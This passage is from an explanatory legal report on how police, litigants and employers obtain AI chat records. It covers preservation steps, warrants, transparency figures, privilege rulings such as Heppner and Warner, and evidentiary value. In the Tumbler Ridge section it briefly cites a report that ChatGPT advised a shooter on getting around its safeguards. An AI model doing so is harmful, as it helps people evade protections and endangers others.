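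1. Define the scope. List every system that holds prompts, outputs or copies of them, including backups, and check which ones the order covers. If it is unclear whether temporary chats count, ask the court before deleting any. Ask for limits by date, product or account, and support the request with figures for volume and cost. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build controls in advance that can pause deletion for one user, region or product.

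2. Separate the data. Move sessions that are due for deletion into a store used only for the case, and remove them from the live systems. Users then no longer see chats they have deleted, and staff can't use them for anything else. Lodge a digest of each batch outside the company, as for ordinary logs.

3. Propose a sample. If the dispute is about how often something happens, offer to keep a random selection of the deleted sessions. One in a hundred would be 13,600 over the 136 days. Agree on how to draw it, and copy the chosen sessions to safe storage immediately, so that routine deletion can't remove them as it allegedly did with OpenAI's sample. If the dispute is about what one employee did, offer to keep all of that employee's relevant sessions instead.

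4. Remove identifiers from any copy that leaves the company. Try the redaction tool on a thousand sessions first and let the other side check that the result is still usable. Replacing each name with a consistent code is often better than blacking it out, because readers can still follow who did what. Keep the original intact under tighter access, since the court may later need to know who a user was.

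5. Restrict access. Name the few people who may open the store, and record each time they do so and why. OpenAI limited access to a small, audited legal and security team.

6. Tell users. Explain which chats the company is keeping, why, who can read them and when it will next review the position. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman raises privacy concerns over judge's order* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's notice, which answered most of these questions in plain language. A company with users in Europe should also get local advice before it refuses any request for erasure, and tell the US court about the conflict early.

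7. Resume deletion when the court releases the data. Get the release in writing, and check that no other lawsuit or agreement still covers the same records. In OpenAI's case, the duty to save new chats ended but the duty to keep the old ones did not, so the company needs a separate end date for each. Then destroy the stored sessions, their backups and their encryption keys, and log the destruction. Users who were told that the company was keeping their deleted chats should also hear that it has finally erased them.

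## Obtaining the records and using them against a user

Even if a record survives, whoever wants it usually has to get it from someone else. After discovering the loss on 21 May, the clerk's employer can search its own systems, sue the clerk or go to the police, and each route leads to different records.

### What police can get from a provider

US police have four main ways to approach a provider. The table follows the policy of OpenAI (2026) for users of its US company:

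| Tool | Who has to approve it | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Often only a prosecutor or grand jury | Non-content data, such as name, email address and payment details |
| Search warrant | A judge, who must find probable cause | Content as well, including prompts, outputs and files |
| Emergency request | OpenAI itself | Data that OpenAI believes is necessary to prevent death or serious injury |
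| Preservation request | Nobody | Nothing yet, but OpenAI keeps the data for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks again |

A subpoena or warrant must identify the account unambiguously and give a time period. An officer making an emergency request has to explain why there is no time for ordinary legal process and how the data would prevent the harm.

Preservation requests are useful because getting a warrant takes time. Suppose the clerk had used a personal ChatGPT account and deleted the conversation on 21 May, after his manager first questioned him. OpenAI would normally erase it by 20 June. If the police sent a preservation request on 22 May, OpenAI should keep the data until 20 August, or until 18 November with an extension. But if he had deleted the chat in March, the request would have come too late.

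OpenAI tells users about a demand before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency in which notice could endanger someone. If a court has ordered secrecy, OpenAI tells the user once the order expires. Notice gives users a chance to challenge the demand, but it can also lead a guilty user to destroy evidence, for example by wiping a laptop.

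OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and requires an order authorised by a judge before releasing any user data, including a name. Police outside Ireland generally have to go through their governments, which can take months.

Content has this extra protection in the US partly because of the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on what online services may disclose. Congress had messages between people in mind, so a prosecutor could argue that a prompt typed to a machine isn't a communication. Pfefferkorn (2026) replies in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, even though no human is at the other end. Courts have also treated search queries as content. She points out that a federal agent cited the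 Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI in 2025, but accepts that he may have copied the wording from an old template.

### How often governments ask

OpenAI received 37 government requests for user data in the first half of 2024, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 for the first half of 2026. The percentages below are the share of requests for which the company disclosed some data. The table leaves out the first half of 2025, and the company's page for 2026 gives no disclosure figures.

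| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 (62%) | 8 (75%) | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 (75%) | 13 (77%) | 1 (100%) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (65%) | 75 (83%) | 10 (10%) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data more often for content requests than for non-content requests, perhaps because a judge had already examined most of the content requests. A year earlier, the two rates were almost the same, but OpenAI had received only 13 content requests, which is too few to show much.

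Governments still make very few requests. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so there was roughly one government request for every 2.6 million users.

These counts of requests don't show how many people the police charged or the courts convicted. One request can cover several accounts. Over six months in late 2025, for example, OpenAI disclosed non-content data about 307 accounts in response to 146 requests. A request may also concern a victim or a missing person. US national security demands are counted separately, and OpenAI can report them only as a range, which was 0 to 249 for the same six months. The counts also exclude chats that police found on someone's phone.

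Anthropic gets far fewer requests. As of July 2026, its latest published figures were for late 2025. In that period, it received 20 non-content requests and provided data in 7 cases. It also received two content requests, covering eight accounts in total, and provided data for both. Agencies asked it to preserve data from 29 accounts. Anthropic reported receiving no requests in the first half of 2025.

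When an account belongs to a business, providers often tell police to request the records from that business. Anthropic encourages agencies to do so wherever possible. Microsoft received 190 requests about enterprise customers' accounts in late 2025. In 96 of them, Microsoft rejected the request, had no data or redirected the police to the customer, or the agency withdrew the request. Microsoft had to disclose content in 45. In the payments case, the police would probably end up asking the employer for its own log, which is likely to be better evidence than the provider's records.

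Providers also report users without being asked. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for that figure. Still, the company made more referrals in those three months than it received content requests in the previous six. It also sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation, which passes them to the police.

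Most users who break a provider's rules are more likely to lose their account than to hear from the police. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, many of them probably fake or duplicate. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company overturned 42,000 bans.

### Searching for whoever typed a prompt

Police normally start with a suspect and ask for that person's records. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security used ChatGPT prompts to seek the identity of the user who wrote them. An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of several child-abuse websites, who said he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the answers. According to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, one prompt was about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The government obtained a warrant for the ChatGPT account, and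 OpenAI provided data in a spreadsheet.

The two main accounts of this warrant conflict over whether it requested identifying information. Gizmodo reports that the government didn't ask for any because it believed it already knew who the man was. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) quotes the original Forbes report, which says that the warrant covered names, addresses and payment data. The Forbes report is more specific, so it is probably right about what the warrant requested. But Gizmodo also reports that agents identified their suspect from what he had told the undercover agent, including the places he had lived, a favourite restaurant and his weight problem when he tried to join the military. OpenAI's data may have confirmed his identity, but the agents don't seem to have depended on it.

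Pfefferkorn considers this warrant reasonable because it sought one user, and the long, unusual answers made a false match very unlikely. She worries about "reverse prompt warrants", which would require a company to identify everyone who typed a certain question. Google received similar warrants for everyone whose phone had been near a crime scene. Once it started complying, these grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received, and it eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer do so. When she wrote her 2026 article, the Supreme Court was about to hear *Chatrie*, a case about location warrants. She doubted that any ruling in the case would settle the question for AI.

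OpenAI requires that a request unambiguously identify the account. This offers some protection, but it is a company policy, and the 2025 warrant suggests that the company can find an account from the text of a conversation. Even under a court order, a provider that deletes chats after 30 days can search only the last 30 days.

### Suing the user

The employer could sue the clerk and try to get his chats from the provider. OpenAI accepts civil subpoenas and court orders only from certain California courts, or from other US courts if a California court has endorsed them. The request must specify the product, the type of records, the period and an account identifier, such as an email address. OpenAI notifies the user where it legally can.

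The Stored Communications Act has no exception for civil subpoenas. If Pfefferkorn is right that the Act covers prompts and answers, a provider generally can't give them to someone suing the user, even under a valid subpoena, unless the user consents. The plaintiff could still get the account's non-content data.

OpenAI also says it may object if the person suing hasn't first tried every way of getting the data from the other side. This seems sensible, because the clerk can get it easily. According to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), users around the world made about 1.63 million requests for their own data in 2024, and the company met nearly all of them, in under 72 hours on average. A judge can order the clerk to download his chats and hand over the relevant ones. The download won't include chats he has deleted, but the employer can ask the judge to penalise him if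 he deleted them once he expected a lawsuit.

Litigants are also responsible for what their own AI tools do. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark case in which Airbnb gave the defendant confidential files under a court order. The order required written safeguards before anyone submitted the files to an AI system. The defendant gave an AI agent access to the folder containing the files without those safeguards, and argued that he hadn't uploaded anything because the files stayed on his own drive. On 2 December 2026 the judge ruled that giving the agent access was enough to break the order. She didn't need a provider's log to show that the agent had used the files, because the defendant conceded that it had reviewed an expert's report.

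People can get into difficulty simply because they kept poor records. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a case in which an expert witness's team used AI prompts to choose which documents she would review. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, so her side had to disclose them, but nobody had kept a complete record.

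### What an employer may read

If the clerk used a work account, his employer can often read his conversations without asking a court or the AI provider. ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise both have a "compliance API" that lets a customer's authorised staff export conversations to the customer's monitoring software. The export could include the clerk's question about a rash as well as his payment instructions.

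US law is fairly permissive about employers monitoring the systems they provide, but it sets some limits. New York, for example, requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, and federal labour law restricts spying on employees who are trying to organise a union.

European law is stricter. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer fired him after reading personal messages he had sent from a work account. It held that the Romanian courts should have checked whether the company had warned him about the extent of the monitoring, whether it had a good enough reason and whether something less intrusive would have worked. In Germany, an employer with a works council normally needs the council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor staff.

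By these standards, the clerk's employer could easily justify opening the task in which the bank details changed, and could probably justify reading his other payment instructions from that month. Reading a year of his conversations in the hope of finding another reason to dismiss him would be much harder to defend.

The employer has no administrator access to a personal account, but the clerk's office laptop might still be signed in to his, and a manager might be tempted to read his chats. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a New York federal court found that an employer broke the Stored Communications Act by using a password saved on its computer to read a former employee's private email. The employer would be safer setting the laptop aside, asking the clerk for permission, and going to court if he refuses.

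Employees who use personal accounts for work can therefore leave the most useful evidence where their employer can't get it, often without meaning to. The company's network records may show that the clerk connected to ChatGPT at 10:14, but normally not what he typed. That could be enough to discipline him for using an unapproved service, but not to show that he changed Hartwell's bank details.

### Where the evidence came from

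Provider logs have played a smaller part than one might expect in the known cases against users. In the child-abuse investigation, the suspect revealed his own prompts, and OpenAI supplied records of the account. The FBI also obtained a suspect's prompts to the Grok chatbot through a warrant to its maker, xAI. Agents already knew who he was, so they could specify the account.

In *United States v. Heppner*, the business executive Bradley Heppner faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. FBI agents searched his home around the time of his arrest in November 2025 and seized documents and devices that included about 31 records of conversations with Claude. He had used Claude to work out a possible defence after learning that he was a target of the investigation. The government didn't need to request the records from Anthropic, so they would not appear in the company's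 count of content requests.

Police can also find records on a user's phone. In 2025, police in Springfield, Missouri, investigating damage to cars in a university car park, said a student had let them search his phone. They reported finding a ChatGPT conversation in which he described the damage and asked how much trouble he was in. Because he consented, they didn't need a warrant for the phone or a request to OpenAI.

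The phone case is less clear evidence than it seems that investigators can manage without provider logs, because the ChatGPT app normally loads old conversations from OpenAI's servers. If the company had stored nothing, the police might have found an empty history on the phone. Heppner's documents are a better example, because a saved or printed copy survives whatever the provider does.

The known cases are also a biased sample. An incriminating chat that investigators find reaches the court file and then the newspapers, but if the provider has deleted the only copy, investigators may never learn that it existed. The known cases therefore show that provider logs aren't always necessary, but not how often an investigation failed for lack of them.

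People who sue a provider are more likely to need its logs. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, victims, their families and the provincial government sued OpenAI. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge has ordered the conversations made public. OpenAI had wanted to keep them secret. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* mentions an earlier magazine report that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on getting around its safeguards, which only the full conversations can confirm or disprove.

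### Whether AI conversations are privileged

In US law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer when the client seeks legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. Heppner claimed both protections for his conversations with Claude.

Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the claims of attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. He thought the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to defeat the privilege claim. He also found that the conversations weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed it to train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities, and that Heppner wasn't seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. Heppner later shared the documents with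 his lawyers, but sharing an unprivileged document with a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. The work-product claim failed because Heppner had made the documents on his own initiative and they didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

The point about confidentiality is the weakest part of the ruling. Email companies' terms also let them disclose messages to the authorities, yet US courts accept that an email to a lawyer can be privileged. A customer with a zero-data-retention contract could answer it fairly well, but the objection that Claude isn't a lawyer would still apply.

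On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled the other way in a civil case, *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026). A woman was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the company wanted everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused, holding that this was her work product. The company argued that she had given up the protection by using ChatGPT. Patti replied that AI programs are "tools, not persons", and that a person loses the protection by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one.

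The two rulings' outcomes are easier to reconcile than their reasoning. Heppner had lawyers who could have directed his research, while the woman in Michigan represented herself. The civil rule that Patti applied also expressly covers material prepared by a party. But Rakoff treated Claude as a third party to whom Heppner had disclosed his secrets, while Patti treated ChatGPT as more like a word processor. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs in on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that a Texas judge has since privately read the ChatGPT conversations in dispute and sided with Patti. He rejected the idea that a non-lawyer necessarily gives up work-product protection by sharing information with ChatGPT.

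Commentators disagree about *Heppner* too. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call it a flawed ruling that threatens people's access to legal help, and ask what would happen to a defendant who used an AI translator. This is a good objection, since using a human interpreter doesn't normally destroy the privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling, arguing that the user is effectively talking to someone else. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* considers the chats no more privileged than a Google search, but notes Rakoff's suggestion that the answer might differ if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude. Such an exception would mostly help people who can already afford a lawyer.

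In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to keep deleted chats, its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and proposed an "AI privilege". He thought talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The idea has some merit, because people ask chatbots questions they would otherwise take to a professional, and someone who can't afford a lawyer may have nobody else to ask.

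The law professor Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quotes, objects that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship". Unlike a chatbot, a lawyer owes duties to the client and can lose her licence for breaking them. OpenAI also has an interest in the matter, because chats are evidence in lawsuits against the company. And a privilege for all AI conversations would protect many that don't involve advice. If the clerk's instruction to his agent were privileged, the employer might be unable to use even a perfect log of it.

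A narrower privilege would avoid that problem. It could cover only conversations in which a person sought legal or medical advice, with an exception for planning a crime, as attorney-client privilege has. After his manager questioned him, the clerk could then safely ask a chatbot whether he needed a lawyer, but his instruction to change the bank details would get no protection. Judges would have to decide whether a long, rambling conversation qualified, probably by reading it in private, as the Texas judge did, which would be slow but workable. The privilege wouldn't stop a provider from storing the conversation or a thief from stealing it, because it would only restrict the conversation's use as evidence.

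The existing rules can also help employers. Patti refused to make the company in *Warner* hand over two reports of its internal investigations, because it had prepared them in anticipation of litigation. The clerk's employer might also be able to withhold its lawyers' analysis of the AI log, but not the log itself, since the underlying facts aren't privileged.

### What a chat can prove

If the clerk wrote the prompts, a US court can treat them as his own statements, so the rule against hearsay doesn't keep them out. A qualified person can also certify a copy of the log by comparing digests, usually without testifying. The employer still has to show that the clerk was the one using the account.

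An instruction to an agent is stronger evidence of wrongdoing than a question to a chatbot, because the instruction is part of the act. "Change Hartwell's bank details to the ones in this letter" helps prove what the clerk did, but not that he knew the letter was fake. Fraudsters often send forged letters to honest clerks, and one of them could have typed the same sentence. The clerk's false denial counts against him, though people also lie because they are afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake.

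Questions are more ambiguous. Suppose that in February the clerk had asked a chatbot how long companies usually take to notice that a supplier hasn't been paid. He might have been planning the fraud, or he might have been writing a guide for new staff. To see how much the question should count against him, suppose that a guilty clerk has a 20 per cent chance of asking it and an innocent one has a 1 per cent chance. If the employer already thought there was a 20 per cent chance that he was guilty, the odds would change like this:

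```
prior odds 1 : 4  ×  likelihood ratio 20  =  5 : 1, or about 83%
```

That is substantial evidence, though not enough to convict anyone. Suppose instead that the employer has no suspect and searches the chats of 10,000 payments clerks, one of whom is guilty. About 100 innocent clerks will have asked the question, so almost everyone the search finds will be innocent, as with alerts about rare misuse. The question is therefore far more useful for testing an existing suspicion than for finding a suspect, even though the invented percentages are the same in both cases. A warrant for everybody who typed a particular prompt has the same problem, unless the prompt is as unusual as the one about Sherlock Holmes.

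Investigators also need the model's replies. eWEEK's *Florida AG’s OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims* describes records tied to the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. The records reportedly include questions about when the student union would be busiest and how many victims usually attract media attention. The available reports didn't include ChatGPT's full answers, so it was hard to tell whether ChatGPT had helped him, tried to refuse, or mainly left a record of his state of mind. The questions look very bad for him, particularly the one about when a specific building would be busiest, but the answers matter more for judging OpenAI's conduct.

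In the payments case, the reply could matter as much for judging the clerk. Suppose the agent had warned him that the letter's address didn't match Hartwell's and suggested phoning the supplier, and he had answered "just do it". He could hardly claim to have suspected nothing. If the agent had made the change without comment, the log would leave it unclear what he knew, and the employer would do better to find out who owns the account ending 9026. The bank that opened it should have checked the owner's identity, and it keeps those records whether or not the chat log survives.
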